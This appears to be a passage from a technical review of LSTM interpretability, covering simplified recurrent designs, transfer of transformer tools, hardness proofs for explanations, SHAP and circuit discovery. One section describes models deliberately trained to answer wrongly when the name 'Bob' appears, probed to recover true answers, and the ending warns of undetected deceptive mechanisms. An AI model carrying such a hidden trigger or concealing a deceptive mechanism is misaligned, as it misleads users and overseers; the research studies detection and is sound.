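| Answering questions, BiDAF system (F1) | 77.5 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| Answering questions, DrQA system (F1) | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Parsing sentences (labelled attachment score) | 88.05 | 88.49 | 87.96 | 84.61 |
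| Translating English to German (BLEU) | 38.19 | 37.84 | 36.98 | 26.52 |

The researchers used settings that others had tuned for LSTMs, which favoured the original design. Removing the gates usually hurt performance badly, but removing their dependence on the memory hurt it only slightly. This dependence is the feature that most complicates an explanation, yet it seems to have contributed only modestly to performance on these tasks. However, the parsing and translation systems stacked several layers, so some of their gates could still respond to earlier words.

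#### Two kinds of layer in xLSTM

Pöppel and colleagues designed xLSTM to compete with transformers as a language model, and it can combine layers with and without the feedback. The kind without it, called mLSTM, stores a matrix instead of one number per unit. Leaving aside a scaling step, its update is:

$$C_t = f_t C_{t-1} + i_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The vector $v_t$ is the content to store, and $k_t$ is a key for finding it. A later step retrieves the content by multiplying the matrix by a query vector. If the inputs to the layer are fixed, this memory is also a weighted sum of everything written to it.

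The other kind, sLSTM, keeps the connections from the previous hidden state to the gates. *X-TRACK* (2025), which uses sLSTM to predict vehicle paths, gives the equations and notes that units mix only within separate groups, called heads. This could help researchers, since they can analyse each group's recurrence separately.

Pöppel and colleagues argue that networks need this mixing to track a changing state, as when following the characters in a long story or working out what code does. On language modelling, though, Feng and colleagues point out that xLSTM without sLSTM layers did about as well as versions with them, and sometimes better.

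Recent work on these simplified networks has mostly had other aims. *Minimal Convolutional RNNs Accelerate Spatiotemporal Learning* (2025) uses them to speed up training. *Parallel Scan Recurrent Neural Quantum States for Scalable Variational Monte Carlo* (2026) applies related networks to quantum physics, and suggests classifying models by whether the nonlinearity lies inside or outside the recurrence. For explanation, that distinction is more useful than whether a network has gates. It is unclear whether anyone has analyzed a trained minLSTM or xLSTM as thoroughly as Lakretz and colleagues analyzed an ordinary LSTM. For now, the argument that these simplified networks are easier to explain rests mainly on their equations.

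### Trying transformer tools on recurrent networks

If recurrence were the main obstacle to interpretation, methods developed for transformers should do badly on recurrent language models. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three such methods on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs that can match transformers of similar size in performance.

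One method steers a model by adding a vector to its internal activity. The vector comes from the average difference in that activity between examples that show a behaviour, such as making up facts, and examples that don't. In models with about 3 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer. Some behaviours hardly changed in either model.

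They also steered the recurrent models through their compressed memory. Adding a single vector to RWKV's state just before it answered was enough to make it write a story in French. Compression was an advantage here, because steering a transformer usually means adding the vector at every word it generates.

The second method, the tuned lens, trains a simple translator for each layer to predict the next word from that layer's activity. In both recurrent models, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily from early layers to late ones.

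For the third method, the researchers trained models to answer certain questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They fitted probes on easy questions with the name "Alice", which the models answered correctly, and used the probes to find the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. A probe based on the difference between average activity for true and false answers scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. A related method for detecting when a model was answering as "Bob" worked slightly less well on Mamba than on BTLM.

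These are good results for recurrent networks, but neither Mamba nor RWKV is an LSTM. Both restrict their recurrence to allow parallel training, which avoids the feedback that makes an LSTM's gates hard to interpret. The tuned lens also relies on a stack of layers that each add a little to a shared signal, but the flood model's LSTM has only one layer, so there are no layers to compare. Paulo and colleagues didn't try to trace circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

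### Did researchers simply move on?

LSTMs may be less well understood because fewer people have studied them with recent tools. In 2018, *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* described growing interest in what recurrent networks, including LSTMs, had learned. Shickel and Rashidi found in 2020 that most interpretability research had concerned images and that sequence models had received less attention.

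Language research had largely switched to transformers before it had much contact with mechanistic interpretability, which put LSTMs at a disadvantage. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic interpretability is a fairly new field that began with vision models, and researchers who studied language models were at first mostly unaware of it. Two recent surveys describe the field in terms of transformer parts, with no obvious place for LSTM components such as the forget gate. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) presents it as a way to reverse-engineer transformer language models through their parameters, neurons and attention heads, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) organises its account around attention and feed-forward layers.

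*Towards Transparent AI* also gives a reason to think that transformers are better suited to such work. Attention passes information from earlier words to later ones in a structured way, so researchers can trace which words influenced a prediction. An LSTM keeps no separate record of each word, which makes this tracing harder. Transformers have an advantage here, although the dispute over attention weights shows that the weights can mislead researchers about which words mattered.

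Engineers abandoned LSTMs for reasons other than the difficulty of explaining them. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline of older recurrent networks partly to slow training. The shortage of detailed explanations is therefore weak evidence that LSTMs are hard to explain, especially since a few small teams made substantial progress explaining how they handle verb agreement and Sokoban.

An experiment could test whether LSTMs are opaque mainly because of their architecture or because researchers have neglected them. Researchers could train an ordinary LSTM and a stacked minLSTM to similar accuracy on the same text, then spend equal effort explaining how each one matches verbs to subjects. If feedback from the memory to the gates is the main obstacle, the minLSTM's explanation should be shorter and better at predicting the model's errors. If neglect is the main problem, the two explanations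 should be about equally good.

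## What limits on explanation have been proved?

Showing that no better explanation method is possible takes a mathematical proof. An experiment comparing an LSTM with a minLSTM could only show which is easier to explain with today's methods. Theorists have proved several limits on explaining recurrent networks, or neural networks in general, but most of these limits concern idealised networks, worst cases or exact answers.

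### Undecidable and NP-hard problems

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can solve every case of it. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. If a checker always answered correctly, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stopping if not. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program, though many ordinary programs are still easy to check.

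An NP-hard problem may have an algorithm, but probably not a fast one. "Fast" here means polynomial, with a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of making each letter in a set true or false so that a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" all hold. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but with 100 letters there are about $10^{30}$ possible answers. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for satisfiability and every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

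Both labels describe the worst case. Satisfiability solvers regularly handle large industrial problems because those problems have structure that the hardest ones lack.

### How a recurrent network can run any program

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can simulate any computer. The trick is to store a whole list of symbols in one number. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, outline the construction, which starts with a stack, or a pile of 0s and 1s that a machine can change only at the top. If $w_1$ is the top symbol, a single unit can store the stack as:

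$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{4^i}$$

Adding a symbol $b$ to the top changes $q$ to $(q + b)/4$, and removing the top symbol changes it to $4q - w_1$.

| Operation | Stack, top first | Stored number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0.0625 |
| Add a 1 | 1, 0, 1 | (0.0625 + 1)/4 = 0.265625 |
| Remove the top | 0, 1 | 4 × 0.265625 − 1 = 0.0625 |

The network can also read the top symbol. If it is 1, then $q$ is at least 1/4, and if it is 0, then $q$ is below 1/12. A unit that computes $6q - 1/2$ and clips the result to between 0 and 1 therefore outputs exactly the top symbol. (A full construction also needs some way to recognise an empty stack.)

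Two stacks are enough to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's position, and the other holds the tape to the right. Each move along the tape transfers a symbol from one stack to the other. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017), 886 units are enough to simulate any Turing machine, with one network step for each step of the machine.

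### What no algorithm can always decide

If a network can run any program, answering a question about the network can require deciding whether a program halts, which no algorithm can do in general. Chen and colleagues used this to prove that several natural questions about recurrent language models are undecidable. Their networks have one layer, no gates and ReLU activations, and they compute with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

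No algorithm can always tell whether two such networks are equivalent. The proof uses a network that reads a string of a's while simulating a program. At each step while the program is running, the network assigns a probability of 1/2 to another "a" and 1/2 to the end of the string. If the program halts, the probability of the end rises to about 0.73 for one step. Checking whether the network is equivalent to a simple model that always assigns 1/2 to both would therefore reveal whether the program ever halts. An algorithm that could check equivalence for any two networks would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

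The same network shows that no algorithm can always find the smallest equivalent network. A model that always predicts 1/2 needs no hidden units, so determining whether the network could shrink to zero hidden units would again determine whether the program halts.

Approximate answers don't always avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues built another network that gives some string a probability of at least 0.25 if a program halts, and gives every string less than 0.12 if it doesn't. Even a rough estimate of the highest probability would therefore show whether the program halts.

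Marzouk and de la Higuera extended the argument to automata, proving that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU language model matches a given probabilistic automaton, even one with a single state. Therefore, no algorithm can always calculate the distance between the two, however one defines distance.

The problem is easier for networks whose probabilities add up to 1 over all finite strings. Define the distance between two models as the largest difference between the probabilities they give any one string. An algorithm can decide whether this distance exceeds a chosen threshold by going through strings until those left have too little probability in both models to differ by more than the threshold. But the problem is NP-hard when only strings up to a given length are considered. The table shows what each result covers.

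| Question | Result for ReLU networks | Does it extend to LSTMs? |
|---|---|---|
| Are two networks equivalent? | Undecidable | Chen and colleagues suggest so, without proof |
| Can a smaller network do the same? | Undecidable | Chen and colleagues suggest so, without proof |
| Does an automaton match the network on every string? | Undecidable | Left open for sigmoid and tanh functions |
| Does it match on every string up to a given length? | At least exponential time in the worst case | Not claimed |
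| Does the largest difference exceed a threshold, up to a given length? | NP-hard | Yes, and to finite precision |

Marzouk and de la Higuera explicitly extend only the last result to LSTMs, and its proof has little to do with how an LSTM works. They turn a satisfiability problem into an automaton that gives certain strings a higher probability when they satisfy more of the conditions. The network in the proof has two hidden units and ignores its input, so it gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The automaton makes it hard to find the largest difference between its probabilities and the network's. The proof also applies to LSTMs because they can ignore their input too, but it doesn't show that gates or memory are hard to understand.

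Marzouk and de la Higuera conclude that a trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability is unavoidable. They define interpretability by how hard it is to extract a finite-state machine, and acknowledge that the definition of an interpretable model is still open. Their undecidability theorem is about checking an explanation, not finding one. A researcher could have an automaton that matches a network perfectly but no general method for proving it, just as a program can run forever without anyone being able to prove that it will.

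### What changes with finite precision

The stack construction needs two more bits of precision for every symbol it stores. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so it can hold about a dozen arbitrary symbols before rounding destroys the oldest ones. As *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) points out, modern computers have finite precision, so a real network may be much less powerful than the idealised one.

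Siegelmann and Sontag's idealised network also has unlimited time to compute after reading its whole input, whereas an ordinary LSTM takes one step per symbol. Weiss and colleagues note that this time limit alone rules out full Turing power, because a machine whose running time is proportional to its input's length can use only a proportional amount of tape. When precision is also finite, they compare the LSTM to a counter machine, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes as a finite automaton with an added counter.

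A real LSTM is weaker still, since its counters eventually stop. An LSTM with 100 units carries 100 cell-state values and 100 hidden-state values from step to step. If each is a 32-bit number, the network has at most this many internal states:

$$2^{200 \times 32} = 2^{6400}$$

Because the LSTM has a finite number of possible states, an algorithm can decide whether it accepts the same strings as a given automaton. If the two disagree on any string, they disagree on one shorter than their combined number of states, so the algorithm can test every string up to that length. But the LSTM has $2^{6400}$ possible states, a number with 1,927 digits, so no computer could finish the test.

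Finite precision therefore refutes the claim that explaining a real LSTM is undecidable, but it doesn't make the explanation practical to find or check. A laptop with fixed memory is also a finite machine, and proving that its software has no bugs is still difficult. Practicality depends on whether a trained network has enough structure for an algorithm to avoid checking each state individually. Some networks do, such as the LSTMs with 2,000 state values that Weiss and colleagues reduced to five-state automata, which agreed almost completely with the original networks.

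### How hard are exact SHAP values?

An attribution for a single prediction is a more modest goal than a complete automaton, but it can also be hard to compute. Written as a formula, the Shapley value of input $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $|S|$ is the number of inputs in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, each of the two possible sets $S$ has weight 1/2.

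The result depends on what it means for an input to be absent. Suppose the forecaster wants to leave out the temperature on a rainy day:

- Baseline SHAP replaces it with a fixed reference value, such as the average temperature.
- Interventional SHAP draws temperatures from past records, whatever the rainfall was on those days.
- Conditional SHAP draws temperatures only from days that match the inputs still present.

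If each day in the flood model's 180-day window gets one score, there are about $10^{54}$ sets of days to consider. For some models, an algorithm can use the model's structure to avoid going through them all. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is possible. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or at least as hard as a related class of problems for which nobody expects a fast algorithm.

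| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent inputs, hard for data in general |
| Linear regression or single decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent inputs, hard for data in general |
| Many trees voting on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| ReLU recurrent network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

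Exact baseline and interventional SHAP values for weighted automata can be computed in polynomial time even when the inputs come from a hidden Markov model, so the inputs can depend on one another. Replacing an LSTM with a weighted automaton would therefore make exact SHAP values fast to compute, but they would explain the automaton's predictions and not necessarily the LSTM's.

The results don't cover LSTMs directly, but LSTMs are unlikely to be easier, because exact SHAP is hard for ReLU recurrent networks and for feedforward networks with sigmoid functions. This isn't evidence that LSTMs are unusually opaque. Random forests combine the outputs of many decision trees and have no recurrence, gates or memory, yet they are hard in the same sense when the trees vote on a class. If the trees produce a number instead, baseline and interventional SHAP can be computed in polynomial time, so the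 difficulty comes from the vote.

These proofs also concern exact values in the worst case. For a network whose output is a probability, averaging over about 74,000 random orderings of the inputs gives an input's baseline SHAP value to within 0.01 with at least 95% confidence, however many inputs there are. This follows from a standard bound on sampling error. That may be precise enough for a clinician who wants to know whether blood acidity mattered more than age.

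### When even an exact attribution misleads

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that more computing power can't remove. The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a chosen baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

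For example, two models each take one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first outputs its input unchanged, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls to 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output from the baseline, which is 1 for both models. But a slightly larger input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, so a user can't predict from the attribution which will happen.

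The theorem extends this to inputs with many parts. From the attribution alone, no rule for predicting how the model responds when an input changes can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. A positive score doesn't mean increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made the second mistake by treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

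The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its real value, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the class of models can represent functions of enough different shapes. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The flood model's rainfall and temperature readings fit the first condition better than words do, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values.

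This theorem is also a worst-case result, because it requires a rule to work for every model in the class. To check whether the problem is limited to contrived models, the paper also studies random polynomials and reports experiments on eight standard datasets. The attributions could fail in these cases too.

The proposed solution is to test the model directly. If the forecaster wants to know whether less rain would have lowered Thursday's forecast, she can run the LSTM again with less rain. For a clearly defined question like this, repeated runs can do better than a complicated attribution method. The theorem therefore rules out using one set of scores to answer every such question, but it doesn't rule out answering them in other ways.

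*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau's result is unsurprising because nobody should expect a simple sum to describe a complicated function. The paper raises a stronger objection by proving that standard attribution fails for some very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of inputs. Contextual decomposition does something similar when it scores a phrase as a unit instead of dividing the interaction among its words.

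### Which inputs are enough?

An explanation can also be a short list of inputs. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values fix the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that can change the prediction if their values change. In the delirium model, ventilation and blood acidity might together be a sufficient reason for a patient's prediction.

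Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for models that people consider transparent. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) recount an earlier proof that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. This kind of hardness therefore doesn't make a model a black box, unless decision trees are black boxes too.

Bassan and colleagues also consider reasons that only have to hold with a certain probability. Explaining a single prediction this way is still NP-hard, but they found a fast method for global explanations, which average over a fixed dataset. The method starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time, keeping each removal only if the average probability stays above the target. This works because knowing one more input never lowers the average. But it can lower the probability for a single prediction, so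 there the same method can stop too early or miss a smaller set of inputs.

The global method produces a list with no unnecessary inputs, though not always the shortest possible one. Bassan and colleagues also prove that a fast algorithm can find a list whose length is within a constant factor of the shortest. They show that no fast algorithm can guarantee this for single predictions, under the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm.

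Because the global method treats the model as a black box, it should also work on an LSTM classifier with a fixed number of inputs. But continuous measurements would cause a problem. If no two patients in the dataset have exactly the same blood acidity, that value alone identifies the patient and so counts as sufficient. Researchers would first have to group the measurements into ranges, and the explanation could depend on the ranges they chose.

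### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Mechanistic explanations concern the units inside the network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) define a circuit as a subset of a network's units, and call it sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other units are switched off. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which have no recurrence or gates.

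Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size for one input is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed circuit is quick to check. The problem remains hard in networks with few layers, and fast algorithms can't guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. It is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. For sufficient reasons, by contrast, global explanations were easier than explanations of a single input, because the global ones only had to hold on average over a dataset.

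Finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output is also NP-complete. In the study of subject–verb agreement, for example, testing 1,300 units one at a time takes 1,300 ablations, but there are about $4 \times 10^{24}$ ways to choose ten of them. Lakretz and colleagues found their ten short-range units with the help of a probe, not by trying every set.

Other searches are easy. An algorithm can quickly find all the units that exceed a threshold on one set of inputs and stay below it on another, which is roughly how researchers found units for quotation marks. It can also quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change it. Suppose the full network gives the right output and the network with every unit switched off doesn't. If a researcher switches the units off in a fixed order, the output must go wrong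 at some point. By repeatedly halving the search range, she can find such a point among 1,300 units in about 11 tests. The units still on just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit, though it may include many unnecessary units.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods often find quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why the circuits can look convincing and still fail on new inputs. Their hardness results are for the worst case. They acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against this. The proofs apply to the multi-layer perceptrons in transformers but not to LSTMs, so they give no reason to regard LSTMs as uniquely hard to explain.

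#### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that some circuits can be proved faithful to the full network. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. The bound covers every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. On standard image models, their circuits stayed faithful throughout such regions, while tiny changes to the input could make circuits that other methods found by testing samples unfaithful.

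One of their examples also shows why removing units one at a time can mislead. Three units output $B$, $A$ and $A$, and the network combines them with exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of $A$ cancel, so the result is always $B$. Removing either copy makes the result wrong when $A$ is 1, so each copy looks essential, but removing both leaves the result correct.

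Hadad and colleagues can guarantee that no single unit in a circuit is removable, but the number of checks needed may grow with the square of the network's size. A network of 1,300 units could need on the order of 1.7 million checks, each a proof about infinitely many inputs. Exact verification is possible for networks made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU networks. An LSTM's sigmoids, tanhs and products would need approximate bounds, and any looseness in them could build up from one time step to the next until the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

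## Could a faithful explanation be too long to understand?

A circuit that software has proved faithful may still be too large to help anyone. If the circuit for predicting the next word contained 900 of a network's 1,300 units, nobody could follow it. This problem of size is separate from the hardness theorems, which concern how long a computer needs to find or check an explanation.

### Why accuracy might require length

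In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students learn to understand this code. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who can explain how it recognizes a cat. They conclude that, at least so far, an explanation has to be compact to count as understanding.

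Some tasks can be explained briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording think its rules have a heavy tail, meaning that the rules left out of any short list would still improve play a great deal. A network that plays well would have learned many of those rules, so a faithful explanation would have to include them too. Much knowledge of the world is similar, since no principle would let anyone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them.

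In their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply this argument to large AI models. Such a model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, the model itself could probably be far simpler. They also warn that compression loses the rare cases that no simple rule covers, where the risks often lie.

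The mismatch is smaller for many LSTMs. The recurrent weights in one of the flood model's LSTMs take up about a megabyte, so a one-kilobyte explanation would be about a thousand times shorter than the weights, rather than a billion times shorter.

Rudin (2018) makes a different argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where an "explanation" is a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust it. Even an accurate imitation may work differently from the original. For example, an imitation of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history could use race, because race is correlated with both.

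This doesn't prove that a faithful explanation must be long. If the two-row parity table always matched an LSTM's answers, Rudin would advise using the table and discarding the LSTM. Her warning about imitations that use different inputs applies less to mechanistic explanations, because researchers can test those by intervening on the network.

Rudin also argues that accurate models don't have to be complicated. A model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. This weakens the argument from size, because a complicated model may have learned little more than a short rule can capture. However, her claim is mainly about data with meaningful, ready-made variables, and she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in tasks such as computer vision.

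### When a large network learns something simple

A network's size limits how complicated its solution can be, but the solution may be much simpler than that limit allows. Weiss and colleagues, for example, reduced large LSTMs to five-state automata. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a linear network of 5,000 units whose activity stays within six dimensions. The network's connections were deliberately restricted, so this example doesn't show that training would produce the same simplicity.

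Training sometimes simplifies a network. In grokking, a network for a long time seems only to memorize its training data, then suddenly starts doing well on new data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network's internal complexity typically falls during this change. Many researchers believe that training favours simple solutions in general, but they have described this tendency precisely only in very specific settings, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026).

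Even small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny models, includes recurrent networks without gates that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Units | Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

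Under ARC's demanding standard, an explanation must let us estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, not by testing it on examples. ARC scores the explanation in bits, which measure how surprising its checks and any unexplained accuracy are. For the smallest network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, four further comparisons add 4, and confirming that two pairs of coefficients are almost equal adds about 22. The network is fully understood if this total of about 40 bits is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it.

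In the largest of the three networks, ARC found units that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one input left out. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they had accounted for only five of the trained network's 16 units, and most of the others had dense connections, so they still didn't know how the trained network did the task.

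All 432 parameters would fit on a page, so their number isn't the obstacle. There may be no explanation much shorter than the weights, or there may be one that nobody has found yet. An LSTM with 16 units would need about 1,250 parameters for the same task, even without biases.

### Separating rules from facts

An explanation can be understandable even if part of it is long. For a network that classifies reviews, a paragraph can describe how word scores add up and how "not" changes them. The scores of 10,000 words would fill a long appendix, but a reader could look words up in it as in a dictionary.

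Lillicrap and Kording suggest a similar division between compact principles and data that can't be compressed. They locate the principles in the network's design and training, and doubt that a trained network doing a complicated task has a compact description. Physicists can summarize a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom, but Lillicrap and Kording argue that the analogy fails for brains because atoms are interchangeable and brain cells may not be. An LSTM's units also differ from one another. In sentiment analysis, a position on a line still summarized much of what hundreds of them did, but sentiment may be an easy case.

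Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can already measure everything in a network. They want a theory that leaves out most of the detail, because one as detailed as the network itself would be of little use. Their theory would mainly predict broad quantities, such as how performance improves with size. It might explain why LSTMs tend to learn line attractors, but it might not identify which units store information about snow in the forecaster's model.

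An explanation can also cover just one behaviour, such as how an LSTM matches verbs to subjects. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook object that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and they consider that understanding necessary for safety. They recommend a coordinated search for mechanisms instead. But *Unboxing the Black Box* finds that most mechanistic research also addresses only fragments of a network.

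Software may be able to use explanations that nobody could read. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes mathematical explanations in place of natural-language ones, with the aim of verifying that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. People would need to understand the guarantee but not every step behind it. Such a guarantee would make the network safer to use without making it understandable in Lillicrap and Kording's sense.

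The search for explanations will be easier if similar networks learn similar mechanisms. If they don't, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, the search would become combinatorially unsolvable. The Italian LSTMs are encouraging because nearly all of them stored grammatical number in the same way. Automating the search has been less successful so far. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for examining a network's internals give AI agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour alone.

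### How much behaviour does each extra rule explain?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a tension between accuracy and simplicity, and considers an explanation good if it improves on the best available trade-off between them. This suggests a way to test the argument from size. Researchers could write explanations of increasing length, use each to predict a network's answers on new data, and record how often the predictions are right.

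The figures below are invented. They show the share of days on which an explanation's forecast is close to the LSTM's, for two imaginary flood models.

| Rules in the explanation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 80% |

Ten rules describe most of what Model A does. For Model B, each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds only 15 percentage points to the share of behavior described. At that rate, describing 95% of its behavior would take 100,000 rules. If the best explanations of real LSTMs followed Model B's pattern, the argument that faithful explanations are too long to understand would be much stronger.

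The overall percentage could still be misleading. If floods occur on 2% of days, ten rules could match Model A on 95% of days and miss every flood. Researchers would therefore need to score rare, important cases separately, which would also address Hendrycks and Hiscott's concern about compression. They would need to count any lookup tables toward the explanation's length, too.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured a related trade-off in 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give much more attention weight to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. The researchers used this explanation to write proofs of a minimum accuracy for each network, and estimated each proof's length by the number of calculations it requires.

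| Proof | Approximate calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every possible sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into parts and test far fewer sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening it by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The networks are just as accurate in every row, but the guarantee falls because the shorter proofs have to assume that small unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way. The explanation may therefore predict the networks' usual answers much better than the guarantee suggests.

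Another proof of about the same length as the third guaranteed only 34.9%. A poor result may therefore mean that researchers haven't found the best explanation of that length, so a measured curve doesn't establish how good an explanation of a given length can be.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured such a curve for an LSTM. The extended bag-of-words model comes close to providing one point, but its published score measures accuracy on reviews, not agreement with the LSTM. A fuller curve might be easy to produce for small formal languages. The L* algorithm proposes a series of automata, usually of increasing size, so researchers could plot each one's agreement with the LSTM against its number of states.

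Estimates for large models are even less certain. Barez and colleagues say that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. They illustrate the danger of partial coverage with a hypothetical figure of 30%, and say it is unclear how much information a human-readable account discards. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task. Those neurons performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The explanation was clearly incomplete, but the study doesn't show how long a complete one would be.

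Researchers also disagree about what a complete explanation would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation's fit to a model is well defined. Barez and colleagues caution that several explanations may fit the same evidence. In their example, one team proposed an algorithm to explain networks trained on mathematical group operations, a second called it incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete.

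### Who needs a complete explanation?

An engineer looking for a fault can often manage with a partial explanation, because she can test it by trying a repair. Ming and colleagues improved their review classifier this way without explaining most of its units. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey that found organizations often use explanations only for internal troubleshooting. Rudin warns that a poor explanation can make troubleshooting harder, since the engineer then has two models to debug.

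A clinician has to decide about one patient and may have information that the model lacks. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not realize this. Similarly, a doctor using the delirium model needs to know which information it never receives so she can allow for it, but she doesn't need to know what every unit does. An explanation that is right for 90% of patients will help her only if she can tell whether it is right for her patient.

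A regulator may need assurance about untested cases, where partial explanations are weakest. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much of a network they examined. A network may still contain a deceptive mechanism even if researchers find none among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

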